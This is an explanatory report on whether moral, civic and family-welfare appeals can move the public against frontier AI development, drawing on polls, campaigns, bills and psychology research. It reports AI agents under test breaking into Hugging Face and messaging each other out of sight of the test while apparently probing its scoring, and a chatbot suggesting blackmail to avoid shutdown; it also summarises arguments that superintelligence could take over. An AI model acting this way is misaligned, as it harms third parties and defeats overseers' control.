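# Can moral and civic appeals rally the public against dangerous AI development?

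## The question and the steps from an appeal to a policy

Campaigns about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) reached a wide public after the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Some campaigners want safer products for children, workers and consumers. Others want companies to slow or stop work on the most capable systems, because they fear that humans could lose control of them and that a great many people could die. Both groups ask citizens to sign petitions, write to legislators, attend hearings and vote, but they give different reasons for doing so. People disagree about whether any of these reasons can move enough of the public, and whether doing so changes what AI companies build.

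### Three kinds of appeal

A family-welfare appeal asks people to act for the safety or future of their children and relatives. Megan Garcia made one to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025. She testified that her 14-year-old son had killed himself after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot, and she urged Congress to protect other children.

A civic appeal asks people to act as citizens. PauseAI, a campaign group that wants an international halt to the training of the most powerful AI systems, makes one when it gives supporters draft letters to their elected representatives.

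A moral appeal is an argument that an action is wrong, not only costly or risky. Pope Francis made one in June 2024, when he asked the leaders of the G7 countries to ban lethal autonomous weapons. He said that "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being," an objection that would apply even to a more accurate weapon.

Any of these appeals can include an extinction warning, a message that advanced AI could kill all or nearly all people. A campaigner can tell a mother that AI could kill her children, tell a voter that Congress is ignoring the danger, or tell either of them that no company has the right to take that risk. The main alternative to an extinction warning is to talk about everyday harms such as job loss, injury to children, higher bills, and loss of privacy.

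### What counts as dangerous development

Dangerous AI development here means training systems that could escape their makers' control or cause mass harm. It concerns frontier AI, which covers the most capable systems at a given time and the work of training their successors, and ultimately superintelligence, AI that would exceed human ability in nearly all mental tasks. Harmful use of an existing product is a different matter. Garcia's complaint was about a chatbot already on sale. A law that kept such chatbots away from teenagers would not restrict large training runs, nor would a cap on training runs remove chatbots that teenagers already use. A campaign can therefore win a good deal on products and nothing on development. The two do overlap, since one model can be both a product and a step towards the next one, and a company that fears lawsuits over its products may grow more careful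 in general.

An incident in July 2026 happened during AI development, before any customer was involved. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI found that its own agents, which it was testing for hacking skill, had likely carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to work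 out how the test's scoring program worked. That is far from an attempt to harm anyone, but the intrusion was real. Campaigners and researchers now base messages on the incident.

### From hearing to yielding

For an appeal to change policy, five things normally have to happen. People have to hear it, believe it, and rank the issue high among the problems they care about, which pollsters call salience. Some of them have to act in public, which political scientists call mobilisation. And legislators, regulators or company directors have to give way.

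A campaign can succeed at one step and fail at the next. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, is an example. He told the Associated Press, in a story the Los Angeles Times ran as *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also mentioned the murderous robots in the film *Terminator*, without apparent scorn. He has heard the warnings and does not dismiss them, but he added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." The appeal fails with him at the step just before action, and another warning would probably not change that.

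Suppose, using invented numbers, that an appeal is aimed at a million people. If half of them hear it, half of those believe it, a tenth of the believers rank the issue high, and a tenth of those act, then only 2,500 people act. Doubling the share who believe would double that number, but so would doubling the share at any other step. Improving one step may also make another worse. A frightening message could raise belief while persuading people that nothing they do will matter.

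Policy can also change without every step in this chain. A few hundred determined residents can sway a town council regardless of national opinion, and a politician who expects voters to become angry may act before they do. At the last step, decision-makers under pressure may pass a different policy from the one campaigners wanted, such as a rule on chatbots instead of a limit on training.

### Three accounts of how people form a view

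Which appeal ought to work depends on how citizens reason, and here there are three broad accounts.

One account is that people weigh consequences. They judge, roughly, how likely a harm is, how bad it would be and what preventing it would require. An appeal then works by changing those estimates, with a documented break-in or a credible forecast of job losses, and it stops working if later evidence is reassuring. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, support this account with a survey experiment conducted in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents chose between pairs of hypothetical regulatory proposals whose features the researchers varied. They favored proposals that put safety first over those that put innovation first by 12 percentage points. This effect was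 about four times as large as that of whether government or industry would be in charge, or whether the rules would be national or international. The preference for safety was strongest among those who saw AI as risky, unpredictable and likely to affect them personally, and it did not vary with left–right ideology.

A rival account is that people take cues from others. Few voters have time to study AI, so they adopt the position of someone they trust, such as a party leader, a pastor, a union or a scientist. The political scientist John Zaller developed an influential version of this account in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). If he is right, the messenger matters more than the argument, and opinion will split along party lines once party leaders take opposite sides. There are signs of that in the United States. President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax". In an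 October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 80% of Republicans who identify with his MAGA movement approved of his handling of AI, against 49% of other Republicans (reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). But 49% of all adults trusted neither party on the subject, which leaves many people without a party cue they are willing to follow.

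Support for restricting AI also varies with trust. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed a nationally representative US survey from 2023. They found that people who trusted government more were more inclined to support slowing AI development or banning advanced systems, while those who trusted AI companies more were less inclined to. This is awkward for campaigners, who are asking a public that distrusts its politicians to give those politicians more power over AI.

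The remaining account starts from moral intuition. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001) that people usually feel that something is wrong first and then look for reasons to justify the feeling. On this view, an appeal works if it makes people feel that someone is crossing a line, and statistics add little. Reassurance does little to undo the effect, because people who object in this way would keep objecting even if the thing proved safe and beneficial, which researchers call consequence insensitivity. Many Americans seem open to such a reaction. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 59.4% at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology will "cross boundaries that should not be crossed". They don't object equally on all grounds, though, since only 39.7% agreed that it would let people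 control nature in ways they shouldn't.

It is hard to distinguish between the three accounts with surveys of this kind. Lundgren and Tallberg could vary the proposals, but not how risky respondents already thought AI was. Someone who instinctively recoils from AI may well justify the reaction afterward by telling a pollster that AI is very risky, and the data would look the same. The study's finding on ideology does not rule out cue-taking either, because a place on the left–right scale is not the same as loyalty to a party, and most of the party leaders' statements on AI risk now in the news came after December 2025. All three accounts probably describe some people some of the time, but the proportions remain an open question.

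### Concern about AI, and support for slowing it

Americans' general concern about AI is high, but among adults as a whole it has hardly changed since 2023. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) covers a survey of 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June 2026. Pew asked whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In the survey, 52% said they were more concerned. That figure rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023 and has hardly moved since, despite three years of warnings, scandals and better models. Age groups did change between 2023 and 2026, with concern rising from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and falling from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. The measure is coarse because people who were already "more concerned" cannot register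 a further increase, and the question is about AI in daily life, not the training of frontier systems.

Polls about the speed of AI development come closer to the subject. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported on an AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 adults, conducted from 24 to 28 September 2026. In the poll, 64% said that AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly. Majorities in both parties were worried, though more Democrats (76%) than Republicans (54%). About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. An Economist/YouGov poll in May had put "too fast" at 71%, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). The two polls had different pollsters and samples, so the lower figure in September does not establish a decline.

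In the poll of 2,545 adults conducted for ABC and the Post from 9 to 13 October, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI. That is a remarkable share for such a claim, but far more saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs (65%) or hack secure computer systems (73%).

People can think AI development is moving too fast without supporting a halt. The clearest numbers on support for a halt come from advocacy groups and are a year old. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns against the race to superintelligence, found that nearly three-quarters of American adults favoured slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds favoured an immediate pause until developers prove it safe. Demand Progress (2025), a progressive campaign group, asked 2,000 adults whether companies should have "to prove their systems are safe before releasing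 them to the public", and 76% said yes. That question is hard to say no to because it mentions no trade-offs, and it covers only the release of AI systems, not their training.

Surveys still find majorities for regulation or safety even when the question mentions a trade-off. Computing's *UK public gripped by fear over AI's impact on jobs* describes a King's College London survey of 2,000 members of the British public, in which two-thirds favoured close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed innovation. Lundgren and Tallberg included the same trade-off in their experiment, and respondents favoured safety in six of the seven countries; in China the result pointed the same way but was not statistically significant. They also found that safety had weaker support among people with high education, high income and managerial or professional jobs, which is the group most legislators and company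 directors come from.

### Where AI ranks among other problems

AI's salience, by contrast, appears low. Each month Gallup asks Americans an open question, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" (Gallup, 2026). In the autumn of 2026, Gallup's *Most Important Problem* had no separate line for AI, and the nearest category, the advancement of computers and technology, stood at 1%. Economic worries dominate such lists. They came first when Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters in July which one issue they most wanted congressional candidates to talk about. They also led in *Americans See Health Care Costs, Deficit, Inflation as Big Problems* (Shepard, 2026), an April survey of 5,103 adults.

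Another survey seems to show the opposite. Chapman University in California asks Americans each year how much they fear a long list of things. In 2026, AI "harming the political process" ranked third and AI "hurting the economy" seventh, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). The Greek outlet Gazzetta reports in *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* that 51.9% of the 1,221 adults interviewed online from 7 to 21 April were afraid or very afraid of the political harm. It adds that the researchers asked these specific AI questions for the first time this year, so AI's arrival in the top ten is weak evidence about whether fear has grown.

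The two results are compatible because Chapman's respondents could fear everything on a list, while Gallup's had to think of a problem unaided. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, measured how this difference affects answers about AI. In the summer of 2024 it asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next century, and estimated that 9% of the public would name AI. When YouGov had offered AI as an option on a list the year before, about 17% chose it. Climate change was more common in the unprompted answers (58%) than in the answers chosen from the list (38%). Rethink Priorities speculated that people may find extinction by AI plausible only once someone mentions it, or that they think of it but feel silly writing it down. An appeal could help in either case, though not by changing people's minds.

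Gallup's 1% probably understates concern about AI somewhat, because a driver who fears losing his job to AI may well answer "jobs" or "the economy". Even so, by the spring only 6% of senior congressional staff surveyed in Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) expected AI or data centres to be among voters' three most important issues in the November midterm elections, while 93% named inflation and the cost of living.

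They may have been too confident. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), AI data centres, the large computing sites that companies use to train and run their models, were a major factor for over half of voters in November. But when voters had to pick a single top issue, they put the economy first and the state of democracy second (CBS News, 2026). The data-centre question was also about a building in the voter's own community, which people can oppose for its water use or its effect on their surroundings without having a view on what a company trains inside it.

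## The case for telling people plainly that AI could kill everyone

Some campaigners think voters rank AI low because the people who understand the danger describe it too mildly. These campaigners want to say outright that superintelligence would probably kill everyone and that governments should forbid anyone to build it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California research group, made that case for a general audience in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that engineers build a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, rather than writing its goals line by line, and that nobody can yet tell from those numbers what it will pursue. If a system much smarter than people had goals that differed from theirs, they argue, it would take the resources humans need to live, and humans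 would lose the fight. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want an international treaty to halt work toward superintelligence.

PauseAI and ControlAI, a British non-profit, take much the same message to voters and legislators. *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that most AI experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims that the whole species is in imminent danger. Whether the warning works is a separate question from whether it is true, but the two are connected because anyone who looks into the warning will soon find experts who reject it.

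### Why a blunt warning might work

The argument starts from the claim that people can understand the danger without technical training. PauseAI's defenders compare it with climate change. They say that few people can explain the greenhouse effect in detail or need to, and that the risk of building something smarter than yourself is even easier to understand. Jeffrey Ladish, a former security engineer at the AI company Anthropic, gave similar advice to a group of video makers in Berkeley. He told them that terms such as "recursive self-improvement" mean nothing to most people, but that strangers in bars and taxis want to hear more when he says, "I think we might all die." On this account, people weigh the consequences of AI, but with very few facts. People do seem able to follow the warning, but it is less clear that someone who accepts it after one conversation would still believe it after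 a confident engineer called it science fiction.

Campaigners also believe that lack of information is a bigger obstacle than disagreement. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, speaks of a "massive awareness gap with the public". If he is right, most people will share the concern once they hear the facts, and the campaign's main task is to reach them. But in October 2026, a third of American adults already told pollsters that they saw a high risk of extinction. Something other than a lack of information must be keeping those people from acting.

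A treaty would require countries to give up a lucrative and militarily useful technology and to let others check that they had done so. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea Miotti, 2026) argues that nobody will accept such terms "without genuine understanding and conviction", and that governments would have to take superintelligence at least as seriously as nuclear war. It therefore calls for a ban, to match the size of the danger. This assumes that politicians and voters scale their response to the harm they expect. An opponent could accept that and still start with a small law, hoping that the agency it created would later do more.

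Soares thinks that starting with small requests does harm. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he discusses SB 1047, a California bill that he describes as more or less requiring AI companies to file annual safety reports. The bill would also have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down. He had advised the drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to ask for stronger powers, but the legislature weakened the bill, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. Soares noticed that politicians such as Senator Ted Cruz and JD Vance kept describing AI regulation as a handicap in the race with China or a favour to established firms. He argues that they had not understood that anyone's life was at stake, and he does not blame them, because people who expected everyone to die would hardly ask for annual reports. He thinks listeners notice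 when a request is too small for the danger described, and stop trusting the speaker.

A friend of Soares who helped write the bill drew the opposite lesson, that the bill was slightly too controversial and a weaker version might have passed. Soares concedes that the episode fits both readings.

Soares's better evidence is how people responded to the book before publication. He recalls that he and Yudkowsky asked seven national security professionals for an endorsement. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment, and famous strangers whom the pair emailed seldom replied. Soares is open about this filtering. The responses are still decent evidence that a retired general or a senior official can hear the warning without dismissing it, which many campaigners had doubted, but they are little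 evidence of how the general public would react.

### Learning that other people are worried too

Another argument for bluntness holds even if no one changes their mind about AI. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. People can share a worry for years without it becoming common knowledge, and each may then keep quiet for fear of looking foolish.

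Suppose 100 members of a parliament privately fear superintelligence. Each would speak up if she expected 20 colleagues to join her, but each guesses that only five would. So nobody speaks, and the silence seems to confirm the guess. A campaigner who privately collects 21 names and publishes them together can end the silence without telling anyone anything new about AI. On this view, a public warning is useful even to people who already believe it, because it shows them that others do too.

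Soares says that in June 2025, none of the members of Congress who had praised the book to him in private was willing to endorse it publicly. Fifteen months later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence. Sanders urged others to follow, saying, "Candidates have got to start talking about it now" (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*).

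The argument relies more on people taking cues from one another than on their weighing consequences, since each person responds to the number and standing of the others. It also works only if the imaginary members fear superintelligence enough to act once they feel safe, a condition campaigners do not always mention. If their worry is real but mild, or if inflation matters more to them, publishing the names will achieve little.

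The Future of Life Institute released its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025 "to create common knowledge" of how many experts and well-known people oppose racing to build superintelligence. It is the largest such attempt so far. Signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in".

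The signers include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited living scientists; Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak; the businessman Richard Branson; Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser; Steve Bannon, President Trump's former strategist; and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* describes them as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. Almost 65,000 people had signed within weeks. The institute's later figures conflict. The Statement's page gives 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from the campaign site Ekō, whereas the institute's list of open letters gave 134,015 in 2026. The lower figure may be older, since its page is undated.

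Even the higher figure is small compared with the nearly two-thirds of American adults who, in the institute's own 2025 poll, wanted development to wait for proof of safety. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. If every signatory were an American adult, about one adult in 2,000 would have signed. Most of the other supporters have probably never heard of the Statement, so the low share doesn't prove that they are indifferent. But it does suggest that most Americans don't yet know how many others agree with them. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz raised this when the Statement came out, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. He supported the Statement and thought common knowledge was important, but said that such knowledge very clearly did not yet exist.

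### ControlAI's campaign

ControlAI has tested the plain warning more thoroughly than any other group and has published many of its figures. It reaches the public mainly by paying people who already have an audience. The videos on its own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million and an episode of the science programme SciShow that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million. By January 2026 the group had worked on 14 such videos, with creators whose channels had more than 20 million subscribers combined.

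Viewers can then use an online tool to write to their representatives. Miotti reports that more than 30,000 people in the United States and Britain had used it to send over 160,000 messages by January 2026. ControlAI says on its website that British lawmakers support the campaign "in part" because of thousands of messages from the public.

That part seems to be small. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (lgonza, 2026) estimates that more than 10,000 emails from British subscribers led directly to between five and ten signatures from lawmakers, or at least 1,000 emails per signature. Meetings did far better. About three staff members wrote to parliamentarians they had not contacted before, briefed those who agreed to meet, and asked them to sign a statement. Of those who were not already supporters, 48.5% signed. The analysis comes from members of a group that collaborates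 with ControlAI, a conflict of interest they declare. It could well err in ControlAI's favour, but its low estimate for emails makes the public campaign look weak.

The number of signatories passed 100 in December 2025 and reached 125 by 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The latest count, given by the Labour MP Alex Sobel that summer, is "over 125". This is fast by British standards. Zero Hour, a campaign for a climate and nature bill, took about five and a half years to sign up 246 parliamentarians. A separate ControlAI statement in Canada has the support of more than 30 MPs and senators, according to the AI Governance Tracker.

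Bills followed, though none has become law. In March 2026 Sobel proposed amending a cybersecurity bill to let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs backed the amendment (Computer Weekly, *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*), but the government later rejected the idea.

On 8 September he introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that the bill defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage British security because it can displace or get around the human authorities. Developing one would be a crime punishable by large fines or prison, and the government would have to seek a worldwide ban. The government had already declined to support the bill, but it was "exploring" narrower action on national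 security, according to Figueiredo (2026) in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. Parliament set the second reading for 13 November. Bills from individual MPs rarely pass without government support, and their sponsors often use them to draw attention to an issue.

ControlAI also advised on the American bill from Sanders and Casar, which goes further. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House version would ban superintelligence and pause work on any system trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations until a new federal department had staff and safety rules in place. Reckless violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Both versions went to committee. Sanders plans to reintroduce the proposal when the new Congress meets in January 2027, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented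 threat' and 'national emergency'*.

These bills would apply to dangerous development itself, not only to harmful products, and few other campaigns have achieved that. But ControlAI cannot take all the credit. The bills came weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the Turkish site Mynet, in *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! "Çernobil boyutunda felaket" uyarısı geldi*, reports that the incident did much to raise lawmakers' awareness. The break-in cannot explain the 125 British signatures, which came before it. Most likely, ControlAI had a drafted bill and a list of sympathetic politicians ready when the news broke, though nobody can say how many of those politicians would have come forward without the break-in.

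### What a view or a signature is worth

Reach is the easiest part of such a campaign to measure, but it is weak evidence of what people believe. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, released one about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested that it might use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped at first. He then found another detail in the company's paper and changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", and the video went on to get 10 million views. The view count doesn't show whether viewers came away worried about superintelligence or remembered the video a week later.

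Hank Green is a more awkward example, because hearing the argument did not persuade him. He stars in SciShow, which ran the episode that ControlAI sponsored, and he has interviewed one of the two people who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Few members of the public have heard the argument so directly. Yet he told the Inquirer that, while he took all the points of view seriously, he leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". His response doesn't show how most people would react, and the psychological reasons why people resist such warnings are a separate subject.

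Signatures need the same care, because people can sign for reasons that have little to do with extinction. The introduction to the Statement on Superintelligence lists economic obsolescence, lost freedoms, lost dignity and threats to national security before "even potential human extinction". Bannon and Hinton may have signed because of different fears. The Statement is therefore good evidence that a very large demand can attract broad support, but much weaker evidence that the extinction warning attracts that support.

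The wording that British lawmakers signed is milder than ControlAI's reputation would suggest. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* mentions extinction only by reporting that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have called it a global priority. It adds that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and then asks for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", not a ban. ControlAI may speak bluntly in the meeting, but a cautious politician can accept its written request. By Soares's reasoning, that mismatch ought to reduce trust, yet nearly half of the lawmakers briefed signed.

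Some lawmakers have gone well beyond that text. In a House of Lords debate on 8 January 2026, one peer urged the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence threatens humanity with extinction and to prevent its development in Britain (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In September, more than 70 MPs and peers, 15 of them former ministers, signed a letter asking Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support Sobel's ban (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). That letter is better evidence for warning people plainly than the 125 signatures, because its signatories explicitly asked for the ban after their own government had refused it.

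The letter carried little political risk for them. Voting against their own party would be a harder test. In October 2011, while a campaign called the People's Pledge was collecting MPs' support for a referendum on membership of the European Union, 81 Conservative MPs defied their leaders to vote for one. No campaign on superintelligence has yet put British MPs to a test like that. Nor has ControlAI matched the public pressure behind the Climate Change Act of 2008, when Friends of the Earth and its allies got around 200,000 people to write to their MPs. Most voters already recognised the issue in that campaign, whereas most lawmakers had never heard of ControlAI's issue when it started. ControlAI also started with very little access to the ministers who decide. Official disclosures from late 2024 to the end of 2025 show at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with industry and its supporters,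 and about one with ControlAI.

Officials can also accept the warning and still reject a law based on it. In early November 2026 the city council of Bloomington, Indiana, voted 7–0 to ban superintelligence. Dave Rollo, the councilmember who wrote the ordinance, called superintelligence "an existential risk". Indiana Public Media's *Mocked city council 'superintelligence' ban aims to spur action elsewhere* (2026) reports that he admitted the city could not enforce the ban, but hoped for "a quilt work of hundreds of cities" that would force higher levels of government to take the subject seriously. His hope applies the common-knowledge argument to local government. Two weeks later Mayor Kerry Thomson announced that she would veto the ordinance. According to Indiana Public Media's *Mayor Thomson vetoes superintelligence ordinance* (2026), she acknowledged the risks of AI but objected that nobody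 had explained how the city would identify a violation or what authority it had to act, and that enforcement might mean monitoring residents' private digital activity.

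## The case for starting with children, jobs and daily life

Some campaigners fear the same catastrophe as Yudkowsky and Soares but think campaigns should start with everyday harms, such as a chatbot that draws in a lonely teenager. They would use public concern about these harms to win rules that also cover the most dangerous systems. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for this in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They work for the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that tries to raise public awareness of AI; Blue State, a campaign agency; and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank.

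Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when the public ignores an issue, officials and organised interests settle it, and the AI industry is very well organised. Campaigners therefore have to get the public to pay more attention to AI, and years of extinction warnings have not done so. Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked briefly in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety released a statement on the risk, but stayed very low overall. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, and the resulting lawsuit over a chatbot. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that search data are a rough guide, since they jump with the news and do not show who will campaign.

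### Three barriers to an extinction warning

Trippenbach and colleagues begin their explanation with people's reluctance to think about their own deaths, drawing on terror management theory, which psychologists developed in the 1980s. According to the theory, awareness of death causes anxiety, which people contain by holding on to their self-esteem and their culture's values. A reminder of death should therefore make them defend what they already believe. The researchers infer that a message such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" will catch people's attention, but that most will then dismiss it.

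People also underestimate exponential growth. Suppose, as an invented example, that an AI system can do tasks that take a person one hour, and that this length doubles every four months. After three years, it could do tasks that take 512 hours. Someone who saw the one-hour gain in the first four months and expected the same gain every four months would predict only ten hours. Warnings that AI will soon speed up its own development depend on this kind of growth, and they sound absurd to someone who expects equal gains each year.

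Finally, people engage poorly with dangers that have no link to their own lives. Psychologists have found that people remember information better when they connect it with themselves, a pattern called the self-reference effect. Few people can connect an AI takeover with anything except films, and Trippenbach and colleagues worry that films make the idea seem to belong with superheroes and killer robots.

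The growth barrier affects forecasts more than the warning itself. Understanding Ladish's "I think we might all die" doesn't require people to grasp a growth curve, while understanding a prediction that AI will take most office jobs within five years does. The self-reference effect concerns memory, and people may remember a message without acting on it. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, is also an obvious counterexample, which Trippenbach and colleagues themselves count as a success. They reply that its viewers knew the pictures of Hiroshima, and that millions remembered bombed cities from the Second World War.

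AI had no comparable event when they wrote, but the break-in at Hugging Face is now a small example. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that a message that used the break-in to move from jobs and children to catastrophe did well with both conservatives and liberals.

### How well the theory about death has held up

The evidence for terror management theory once looked strong. In a typical experiment, some participants write about dying and others about dental pain. After a distraction, both groups rate an essay that criticises their country. If the theory is right, those who wrote about death should rate it more harshly. *Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) cites a meta-analysis of 277 experiments that found a moderate average effect, a correlation of 0.35.

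Later researchers have struggled to reproduce it. Treger and colleagues ran five studies and found no overall effect, even when they pooled the data. In 2022 the Many Labs 4 team, with 21 laboratories and more than 2,000 participants, was also "unable to replicate the finding under any conditions," according to FORRT's *Role of consciousness and accessibility of death-related thoughts in mortality salience effects*. In *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?*, Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) pooled 64 results on a narrower prediction, that a reminder of death makes people follow whichever social norm is on their minds. The raw effect was about a third of a standard deviation. After they adjusted for selective publication and flexible analysis, their estimates ranged from −0.36 to 0.15, and several were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

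One part of the theory has held up when retested. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, combined results from 22 laboratories in 11 countries and confirmed that writing about death brings death-related words to mind, especially straight afterwards. They did not test whether people then become defensive, the question that matters for a warning.

One of Treger and colleagues' studies comes unusually close to the AI case. Forty-seven of its 203 participants wrote about all human life suddenly ending. They responded much like those who wrote about dental pain or about losing all their friends and family. In one model that adjusted for age, they rated the anti-American essay more harshly than those who wrote about their own deaths did, but the result was barely significant and the researchers ran many such tests. A group of 47 is also too small to rule out a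 modest effect.

Trippenbach and colleagues call their use of the theory "inferential" and say they have no direct experimental evidence that it applies to AI. Without the theory, they have little basis for suggesting that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with extinction. Their practical advice depends less on the theory, because people may avoid a grim subject for simpler reasons, and because the advice also draws on a test in which 1,063 Americans found messages about jobs and children more compelling than messages about extinction.

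Even if the theory is right, it does not clearly predict that extinction warnings will fail. If reminders of death strengthen whatever norm people have in mind, a warning that also asks them to protect their children might be more persuasive. Extinction warnings also seem to have persuaded at least one audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that after a talk and discussion at Harvard University, the median estimate of existential risk from AI that developers build unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%, and that people who had known least about the subject moved most. But people who choose to attend such a talk, and whose median estimate is already 50%, are hardly typical.

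### From a child's death to general rules

Trippenbach and colleagues think the same habits of mind favour stories about children and work. People judge how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind, so one widely reported suicide can make the danger feel close, and any parent can imagine losing a child. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Of those surveyed, 60% worried about AI replacing human relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Among parents, 52% worried about their child befriending an AI and 69% about their child having a romantic relationship with one.

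Jobs may be a weaker cause than these figures suggest. People in the focus groups cared deeply about jobs, but they often thought retraining was their own responsibility and rarely saw the issue as political. So when 71% of Americans told Pew Research Center in June 2026 that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, many of them may have been describing a private worry.

Trippenbach and colleagues go on to argue that anger about particular harms moves AI up the public's list of problems. Politicians then hear from parents, workers and people worried about misinformation at the same time, which creates what the researchers call "policy demand". Politicians respond with general rules, such as safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. Regulators can later use the same powers and expertise against catastrophic risks. Trippenbach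 and colleagues compare this with how separate concerns about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into environmental policy, but say the comparison is not a prediction.

A broad coalition would also give angry people something lawful to do. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* discusses a violent attack that some opponents of AI celebrated, and suggests the attack may have been a foreseeable result of sounding the alarm before building such a coalition.

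*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, by a technology founder, offers Britain's Online Safety Act as a precedent. The campaign for the law gained force after the death of Molly Russell, whose father spoke out about the harmful content that Instagram's algorithm had promoted. The law covers far more than such content, and it can be extended without a new act of Parliament, since ministers can add priority offences and the regulator, Ofcom, can expand its codes. But it has spread from some online products to others, and it does not limit what an AI company may train. The founder admits that the "least proven claim" in the argument is that such laws overlap with the rules needed for frontier AI.

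### Grievance, and the people easiest to move

According to Trippenbach and colleagues, most people see AI as one of many social, technological and economic changes that are making life more pressured and less stable, rather than as a separate problem. Better-off people tend to trust institutions, because the system works for them, and they welcome AI as part of it. People with less money are more likely to feel aggrieved and to distrust both institutions and AI. Quinnipiac University (2025) found a similar divide in the United States, where 60% of people in households with incomes above $200,000 expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives, compared with 38% of all Americans. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) describes voters who see AI and the cost of living as a single threat from a system "already rigged for the elite".

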